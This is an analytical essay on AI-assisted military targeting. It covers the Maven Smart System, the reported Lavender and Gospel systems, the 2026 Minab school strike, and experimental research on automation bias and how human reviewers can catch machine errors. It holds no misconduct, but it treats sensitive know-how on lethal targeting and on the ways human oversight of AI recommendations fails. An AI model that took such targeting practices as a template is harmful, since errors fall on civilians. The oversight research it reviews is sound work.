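The main American program for this work is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts get through drone video, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. No armed force can hire enough analysts to keep up with that volume, so software has to choose what people look at first.

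A Maven user sees a map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models find objects in the images and put a yellow box around any they classify as a possible target. The user can check the label, select the target, compare the available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program. A language model answers questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has filled this role.

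CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, partly because people still validate the labels. The interface is weak evidence for that conclusion, because an analyst can correctly confirm that a yellow box contains a two-storey building with a wall around it and still not know who uses the building.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, makes a better case for it. He said in March 2026 that before such software, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that rate, an hour's work on a target included less than two minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could spend the full hour analysing that target, or spend the same two minutes on each of 33 targets. Maven makes either possible, and commanders decide how analysts use the time.

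Joining the systems up also removes some accidental buffers of the kind Perrow described. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That was slow and created many chances for copying errors, but each transfer also put the target in front of someone who might notice that it looked odd.

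### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's productivity comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American history.

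The corps achieved this in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Participants practised finding possible targets, filtering out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to units. They started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Emelia Probasco's team attended one development exercise in June 2023 and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors over about eight months.

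The comparison measures how much targeting work a given number of people can do, not how often they make mistakes. A cell could match its predecessor's output while rejecting a smaller share of wrong targets. Review in an exercise also differs from review in a war, because practice targets have no civilians living in them. The head counts may not be fully comparable either. At least 21 companies helped to build the system, and their engineers did some of the work that staff officers once did by hand, but the 20 doesn't include them.

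The small cell had one advantage as a check on the machine because the software's developers were close at hand and updated it every 90 days. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. A duty officer who finds the same fault in the middle of a campaign may have nobody to report it to.

Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. To meet that goal, a cell of 20 could spend only 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision, or 24 seconds each if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all had to review it.

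### Lavender and Gospel

A very similar number caused an international argument in April 2024, when +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published an investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call. It covered Lavender, a system that the magazine said the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The previous November, the magazine had written about the Gospel, a system that recommended buildings and other structures as targets.

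The allegations came from six Israeli intelligence officers whom the magazine did not name. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man. According to the six, the army had approved broad use of the system after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. They also said the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

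If those figures were right, the 20-second check could have caught very few of the errors. A 10% error rate among 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and checking the target's sex would catch only the women among them. A man who shared a militant's name or had been given that militant's old phone would pass the check.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules. Without the military's records, outsiders cannot test its account of what the software did or how much the analysts did.

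In December 2024, The Washington Post reported disagreement inside the Israeli military about the quality of AI-produced intelligence and about whether people scrutinised the recommendations enough. It also reported an intelligence official's statement that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation. That requirement alone does not set a minimum review time, so an officer could meet it with a 20-second review.

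Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post's article, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make the point in a footnote and treat the controversy as outside their paper's scope, so their view is an informed reading of the reporting rather than the result of a separate investigation.

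The Israeli military used software to help produce targets, and it says people reviewed them. How long the reviews took is disputed and probably varied between units and periods of the war. But the two sides of this dispute are closer than they seem, because the magazine's own sources said that commanders had set an acceptable error rate and a limit on civilian deaths. If Kahn and colleagues are right that these choices mattered more than the reviewers' haste, then people made the most important judgments before any reviewer saw a name.

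### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes. According to CSIS, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that the total had passed 2,000 by the sixth day. After three weeks, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

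Stanley gave the fullest official figure at a conference in September, saying that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026) gives the same total at the one-month mark. The average is therefore about 340 or 430 targets a day, a difference that matters little here.

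It is harder to say how much of this the software made possible. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven. According to NDTV, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said the opening attack was twice the scale of the start of the 2003 war in Iraq. The forces in those two wars had different aircraft, missiles and enemies, so neither ratio isolates the effect of AI. Planners had also prepared many targets in advance, and no official has published how many of the 13,000 were already in American files and how many a machine found first.

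Officials say AI sorts information and speeds up the work. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Centcom spokesman, told Bloomberg that AI initially screened incoming data so that specialists could focus on deeper analysis, according to a Russian-language summary, Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*. He described the systems as tools that help experts within a process that follows American policy, doctrine and law. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV. No public evidence contradicts that, but it is harder to establish how closely people checked the AI's recommendations. It remains unclear whether analysts had the capacity to assess them, according to ARI's advocacy paper.

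Strike figures can't show what happens to review when AI produces targets by the thousand, because they count only the targets that got through. An outsider would need to know how many recommendations people refused to work out even an override rate. When Newsmax reported on Maven in April, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance.

Maven also gained users quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the September conference that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, according to Harper. Not all of them work on targets, but about half of all users had used the system for less than nine months and had learned it during a war.

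### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, next to a naval base the corps still used.

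Within days, two American officials told Reuters that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible but had not reached a final conclusion (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). The United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

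The Pentagon has not released the investigation's report, so its findings are known only through officials who took part and spoke to journalists anonymously. They told the Los Angeles Times that no single decision caused the strike. They blamed old intelligence, a rushed schedule, cuts in the staff who work to protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives much the same list and credits it to Bloomberg News. The two articles are worded so similarly that they probably rest on the same interviews, so the second shouldn't count as confirmation of the first.

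On this account, people made the original error. American intelligence had identified the site as a military compound years earlier. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows bright paint, a football pitch and markings for children's games. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The old classification stayed in the main database. Somebody entered it into Maven with many others, and Maven included the site among its recommended targets for the first day.

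Nothing in the officials' account suggests that a computer-vision model mistook the school for a barracks, but the software did help the mistake persist. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why they expected this. If those personnel took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, they made an error of omission, as many students did in the flight experiment.

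A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government had primary responsibility for the data, but added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract. Some people using Palantir's software thought it was checking the age of the records, which the company had not promised to do.

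After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. That suggests the Minab record was not the only doubtful one, though it doesn't show how many others there were.

In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to regard the Minab strike and another American attack on the same day as war crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times. They also faulted the United States for not taking every practical step to check whether the school was a military target. Their finding is public and concerns verification, so it supports the claim that review failed. However, as quoted by the newspaper, it does not attribute a share of the failure to AI.

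The official report has been delayed repeatedly. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, sources told The Straits Times that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report at least until after the 3 November midterm elections. The Pentagon appears not to have published it since. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would start only once the Pentagon declared the investigation finished. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, though officials say it has been all but complete for months.

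### Decisions made before the list arrives

If an officer at Centcom had opened the Minab file on 27 February and approved it, she would have been agreeing to several decisions that other people had already made. Someone had left a classification unchecked for years, and someone had kept the analyst's note in a separate system. Political leaders had demanded an overwhelming first day, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Hegseth had cut the teams that might have asked about civilians. The officer's realistic choice was whether to trust the process that had produced the file.

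Error thresholds work the same way. Most targeting models give each candidate a score, and a commander sets the minimum score for getting on the list. Suppose the invented targeting cell's usual 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, are the candidates that score at least 90 out of 100. If the commander lowers the threshold to get more targets, the extra candidates will be wrong more often, because the software was less sure about them.

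| Minimum score | Recommendations | Wrong ones | Wrong ones approved if reviewers catch 60% | Catch rate needed to approve only 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| 80 | 2,500 | 230 | 92 | 91% |
| 70 | 5,000 | 830 | 332 | 98% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Moving the bar from 90 to 80 lets through 72 more wrong targets, more than twice as many as the reviewers had been stopping. To make up for a change they didn't choose, the reviewers would have to catch 91% of errors with less than half the time for each case. One of the officers in +972's account said that the number of people Lavender marked kept changing because it depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as a member of Hamas.

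A limit on civilian deaths can replace a judgment even more completely. The law asks a commander to weigh the expected harm of an attack against its military advantage. But if headquarters allows strikes on a certain kind of target to kill up to 15 civilians, and the software estimates 12, a hurried reviewer only has to check that 12 is less than 15. With a limit of 5, she would reject the same strike on the same evidence. Whoever chose the limit decided the case, even though the reviewer will be recorded as having approved the strike and may believe that she weighed the lives at stake.

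Database upkeep gets much less attention than either, and for a building like the school it probably matters more. If one target in a thousand rested on a record as out of date as Minab's, a list of 13,000 targets would lead to 13 strikes based on shared-cause errors. Connecting the analyst's system to the main database might have taken the school off the list before anyone had to review it.

ARI calls the dangers of military AI "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and says that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military is using a system. The first claim is mostly persuasive, but the second is overstated. The Minab account includes a schedule and a staffing cut, and a defense secretary can change either within a week without changing the software.

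Making these decisions early can have advantages. A commander who sets a threshold in peacetime, with lawyers, test results and a month to think, may judge better than an officer at three in the morning. A written limit is also more consistent than the judgments of fifty reviewers, and an inquiry can examine it afterwards. But a policy also covers cases its writers never saw. A limit suited to an isolated depot may be badly wrong for a street of flats, and any mistake in the policy applies to every target it covers. The officer at the end is supposed to notice when a case doesn't fit, but has little chance to when reviewing several hundred a day.

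Senior leaders may not be looking for such cases either. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. If leaders measure success by the number of targets struck, every rejected recommendation looks like a loss to them.

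### Review in several stages

The military answers that no officer reviews a target alone. A proposed target passes through what the military calls the kill chain. The Los Angeles Times lists the traditional participants as intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. Each brings a different skill, so a lawyer who knows nothing about radar signatures may still ask why a military site has a football pitch. On this view, stories about a single click or a number of seconds are misleading because they cover only one stage of the process.

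This is a serious reply and probably explains why many bad recommendations never become strikes. It also fits the evidence that people can make terrible mistakes without large numbers of targets to review. In August 2021, for example, a single drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification.

However, the Minab site went through the same stages, according to the officials who investigated it. Maven now sits between the first intelligence and the later reviews, so later reviewers mostly work from what it displays. Before earlier wars, staff took hours to assemble a list of proposed targets and check it against the aims of the operation, but much of that work took several minutes before the attack on Iran. The officials have not said publicly what each reviewer saw. If every reviewer saw only the old classification, six stages gave the school about as much protection as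 one.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, the reviewers most likely to bring different evidence, did not review the Minab site. These teams map the people and buildings around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Hegseth's cuts reduced them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and left Centcom with one specialist instead of ten. Their reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. It is uncertain whether one would have exposed the mistake, but a specialist whose job was to find out who lived and worked nearby would at least have had a reason to check more than the target's label.

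The last people in the chain could do the least to check the target. A ship's crew launching a Tomahawk normally has coordinates but cannot see what stands there, unlike the F-15E crew who spotted the church in Serbia.

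## What makes reviewers catch more errors?

Better review has to happen before a launch crew receives its coordinates, among people who can still look at the target and reject it. Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch a machine's mistakes, mostly on students and online workers. Some obvious remedies, such as ordering people to check, made no measurable difference.

### Judging before seeing the advice

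Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, or click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed the AI was processing the image.

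| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making participants think before they saw the AI's advice more than tripled their share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI did even better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. These averages imply that when the AI was right, participants who had to think first were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. An armed force might accept that loss because a wrong strike is worse than a missed target, whereas in the meal task all mistakes counted equally.

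None of the three ways of holding back the AI's advice did significantly better than the others, so the experiment does not show that recording an answer first works better than a short wait. Participants found these designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse on it when the AI was wrong, so if a commander let reviewers choose their favourite design, they might pick the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

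To get an officer's own judgment, a targeting cell would have to hide the software's label, mix in pictures of ordinary buildings, and ask her what each building is used for. If every picture came from the target list, she would know before looking that the software had flagged the building. She would need more time per case, and the extra buildings would lengthen the queue.

### Evidence from a separate source

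Making a judgment before seeing the software's answer does little to help an officer whose only source is the outdated database, because she will also conclude that the building is a barracks. She needs to check a source that could contradict the database.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 23 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and other readings. At the end of a 100-minute run, the aid named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Four-fifths of those students had not opened all the readings they needed, but the rest had opened every one and still followed the aid. The students who caught the error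 had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) suggest in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that some people who follow advice despite a contradictory reading have looked at the reading without taking it in, rather than discounting it. They also describe an earlier experiment in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft although the feel of the controls contradicted it.

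An armed force could give the separate source to someone who doesn't know what the software concluded. An imagery analyst would see this week's picture of the building without a label or score and report what it shows. She could not discount the picture in favour of advice she had never seen. If her report conflicted with the software's conclusion, the case would go to a more senior officer. This would take an extra person's time on every target, and it would help only if the picture showed something that the database did not. An aerial photograph of a large building might not show who lives there.

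### Explanations and confidence scores

AI explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with almost 20,000 participants. It concluded that explanations can strengthen misplaced trust if they are too technical, too demanding or even too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

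Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely assess each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. In their experiment, the AI suggested replacements for an ingredient in a pictured meal and gave the carbohydrate savings and similarity in flavour of each. This information didn't help people spot the mistake, because the AI had misidentified the ingredient to replace. They could have noticed by comparing the picture with the AI's list of the ingredients it had recognised, which left out the one that mattered.

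Romeo and Conti recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the advice independently. For the old barracks, the screen could show when someone last confirmed the building's use and prompt the officer to check the recorded use against a recent image.

### Training people on the machine's failures

During training, half the students in the life-support experiment met two faults that the aid failed to announce. The other half only heard that such failures were possible. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. At the next missed fault, the rates were 22% and 18%, probably because the warned students had learned from the first one. If reviewers in a targeting cell have to learn the same way, people might die from the first error they miss.

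The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. Students who had practised with missed alarms were as likely as the others to accept the false diagnosis. In a related experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, false diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them monitor the system more closely when no alarm had sounded. An officer who has practised spotting misread images may therefore trust the database as much as before. The groups were small. The students were also tested on the same day they trained, so the effect might fade over a long deployment.

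Skitka tested a simpler kind of training in a second flight experiment with 144 students. Some students were told that they could verify the automated assistant's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Students in these groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of six wrong instructions, respectively. Explaining the errors raised the catch rate from 36% to 57%, but neither ordering students to verify nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction had a significant effect. None of this training reduced the number of events that students overlooked when the assistant did not alert them.

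Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This fits Skitka's result, in which even the best-performing group followed 43% of the wrong instructions. A short lesson on these errors would cost an armed force very little and seems worth giving, but it would not make the reviewer reliable.

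### A second reviewer and personal accountability

The same experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs overlooked about as many events and followed about as many wrong instructions as the individuals. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share a task. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

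However, the second student in each pair was not a fully independent reviewer, because both watched the same display. Only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. This resembles a busy officer glancing at a colleague's screen. The experiment did not test two officers who record separate judgments based on different sources and can each veto the target. This might catch more errors, but it would double the work and increase false rejections. If each officer independently rejected 5% of correct targets, together they would reject almost 10%.

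The evidence that personal accountability helps reviewers catch errors is mixed. In the cockpit study, Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making pilots accountable, although pilots who felt accountable checked more. An officer who must answer for a strike may care a great deal about her decisions but not know how often they are wrong. Telling her that she caught four of last month's 12 known errors would give her something specific to improve.

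### Planted test cases

Airport security software tests screeners by inserting a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was a test. Managers know how many threats they planted, so they can calculate the share that each screener catches. They could not calculate this share from real bombs, which are extremely rare and may go undiscovered if a screener misses them.

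Suppose the invented targeting cell adds 20 wrong targets a day to its usual 1,000 recommendations. After a week, it has 140 test results. If the reviewers rejected 84 of the wrong targets, their catch rate was 60%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A single day's results would have a margin of about 21 points, narrow enough to distinguish careful reviewers from a rubber stamp but not much else. At 7.2 minutes per case, the tests would take about two and a half hours of the reviewers' time each day.

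The cell would also need to plant targets that investigators had independently confirmed as correct. Otherwise, a team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A team that catches every lorry labelled as a tank may still approve targeting every former barracks where families now live. The testers could include homes, schools and clinics with plausible but outdated military records, and report the catch rate for each kind of error. If reviewers approve all the targets with outdated records, the testers could give them a second source and repeat the test. A higher catch rate would show that the reviewers had missed the errors because they lacked evidence rather than because they were careless.

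Testers could also insert a wrong target at the start of the chain and record who stops it. Suppose three stages each catch 40% of planted errors when tested separately. If their failures are independent, about 22% of the errors should get past all three. If 55% get through instead, the reviewers are probably relying on the same source or on each other. A commander could then tell whether another stage was likely to help.

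Planted cases are more dangerous in targeting than in airport screening. At an airport, a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary bag search, but a planted target mistaken for a real one could lead to a strike on a clinic. The cell would need a safeguard, separate from the reviewers, to keep planted targets from reaching a weapon. Replaying old cases with invented locations on a separate system would be safer, but reviewers might behave differently if they knew the strikes could not happen.

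Tests with planted errors also lead reviewers to expect more errors. The reviewer in the earlier calculation treats a wrong strike as ten times as bad as a lost target. If 1% of real recommendations are wrong, she catches 40% of the errors. If planted cases raise the share of errors she sees to 5%, and she treats every case as real, she catches 73%. Among 1,000 real recommendations, she would then stop about seven of the ten wrong targets instead of four, but she would reject about 98 correct ones instead of 15. That is about 25 more correct targets rejected for each additional error caught, when her own standard justifies only ten. The cell could recover some of those targets by reviewing every rejection again.

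### Time, workload and the freedom to refuse

The 30-second wait in the meal experiment is modest evidence for a minimum review time. It delayed the advice, giving people a chance to form their own view first. Viteznik's proposed five-second rule would instead delay the strike after the recommendation had appeared. An officer who has already read "barracks" might use the extra seconds to open the next file rather than reconsider the recommendation.

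Another experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe suggests that a pause can help even after the advice appears. One version of an aid made repairs automatically unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed interval. People using it spent more time checking the diagnosis than those who had to make the repairs themselves. It is surprising that humans on the loop checked more than humans in the loop, but the interval and practice may explain part of the difference.

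Planted cases could help a commander set a minimum review time and a workload cap. Suppose tests showed that reviewers caught about 60% of planted errors when they had at least four minutes per case, but far fewer when they had less. At four minutes per case, five reviewers on duty around the clock, each with a fifth of their time kept free, could handle 1,440 cases a day. The cell would hold or drop the rest. The cap would fall if a reviewer went off sick and rise if the commander added staff. The force would miss some valid targets because of the cap, and commanders would be most tempted to lift it on the busiest days, when reviewers were under the most strain.

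Reviewers in these experiments did not have to explain to a superior officer why a target got away. To protect reviewers from that pressure, an armed force could require the same paperwork for approvals and rejections, and send disputed cases to an officer whose performance is not judged by the number of strikes. It could also bar superiors from punishing a good-faith refusal, even if the target later proved valid. Planted cases would strengthen that protection somewhat, because a superior who pressed a reviewer to approve a strike might be pressing her to fail a test. The armed force would also need to check reviewers' results on confirmed targets, because the same protection would cover those who reject far too many.

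### The case against relying on review

Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar, argues that rules requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies, mainly for civilian decisions in fields such as criminal justice and welfare. He found that the policies relied on people to correct algorithms, which most research suggested people could not do. Such rules can therefore legitimise a flawed tool by making it seem safe, and shift the blame for its mistakes from an agency's leaders to frontline staff.

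One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin case over COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The state's supreme court worried about errors and bias but let judges consult the scores in sentencing, partly because judges could overrule them. Green points out that American judges often overrule such software, typically for the worse. In several places, they detained defendants whom the software had recommended for release, which raised detention rates. He argues that agencies should improve or stop using any algorithm that is safe only when people frequently override it.

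Green would still allow human review, but an agency would first have to justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed review works, and obtain public approval. Planted cases could supply that evidence for targeting software. Public approval would be harder to obtain because much of the software and data is secret, but legislators or inspectors with security clearance could examine the results.

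His evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He also cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People can catch such errors in some settings, so it is more important to measure whether a particular team can.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, across their experiments, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall averaged 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.27 for decisions between fixed options, such as whether to approve a recommendation. An army with very accurate software might conclude that its reviewers were making decisions worse.

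Accepting all of an AI's answers is sometimes better than having a person review them. When the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person was better, the two together did better than the person alone by 0.46. One set of experiments used an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

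These averages do not apply exactly to targeting, because the studies measured performance on their own tasks and an army may accept lower overall accuracy if it prevents the worst mistakes. Results also varied greatly between experiments. The pooled studies were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and later work has not settled the question. Romeo and Conti's review, which runs to April 2025, supports the finding that explanations are often insufficient. The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues suggests that skill at the underlying task matters, but its AI gave random advice, so no sensible army would have used it without human review.

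The pattern suggests a division of labour. If software recognises vehicles better than officers do, asking officers to confirm every vehicle label may add mistakes. Their time would be better spent checking whether civilians have moved into the compound. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, those combinations did better than either people or AI alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

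Some writers would move most human judgment to an earlier stage. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro imagines soldiers looking for a white van that intelligence has linked to a threat. Most white vans are harmless, so the soldiers must rely on clues such as a van's movements and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if those clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into software. If they are not, he argues, the decision rests on a tired soldier's intuition, which is a poor basis for killing.

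He would have commanders decide beforehand how much risk to civilians and how much risk of missing an enemy they will accept. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of approving each target. He answers the objection that war is too unpredictable for this by saying that a person with only seconds to decide would also find a novel situation hard.

Santoro's strongest argument concerns a reviewer with "no more information than the system itself possesses". An officer who sees only the software's label and score has little to add, and a carefully chosen threshold may well do better than her guess. His argument is weaker when she has information the software lacks. The crew who diverted a weapon from a church in Serbia needed a clear picture of the building, which they got 12 seconds before impact, rather than a better rule for weighing risks.

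In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for having people at the scene. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but says that soldiers in a street have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by the road might be playing, hurt, hiding or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window might be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Designers can write rules for the possibilities they have thought of, but a soldier may notice one that nobody foresaw.

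An officer reviewing hundreds of still pictures at headquarters has much less of that context than a soldier in the street. To use such context, she needs a recent view of the place or a way to ask someone who has one. Commanders could still set limits on acceptable risk beforehand, as Santoro wants. They could let her reject any target that met those limits but looked wrong, though she could not approve one that exceeded them.

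Context did not prevent Ramos's mistake. In August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. With no obvious reason to doubt these reports, he gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He still thinks a person should make such decisions, but he also thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome.
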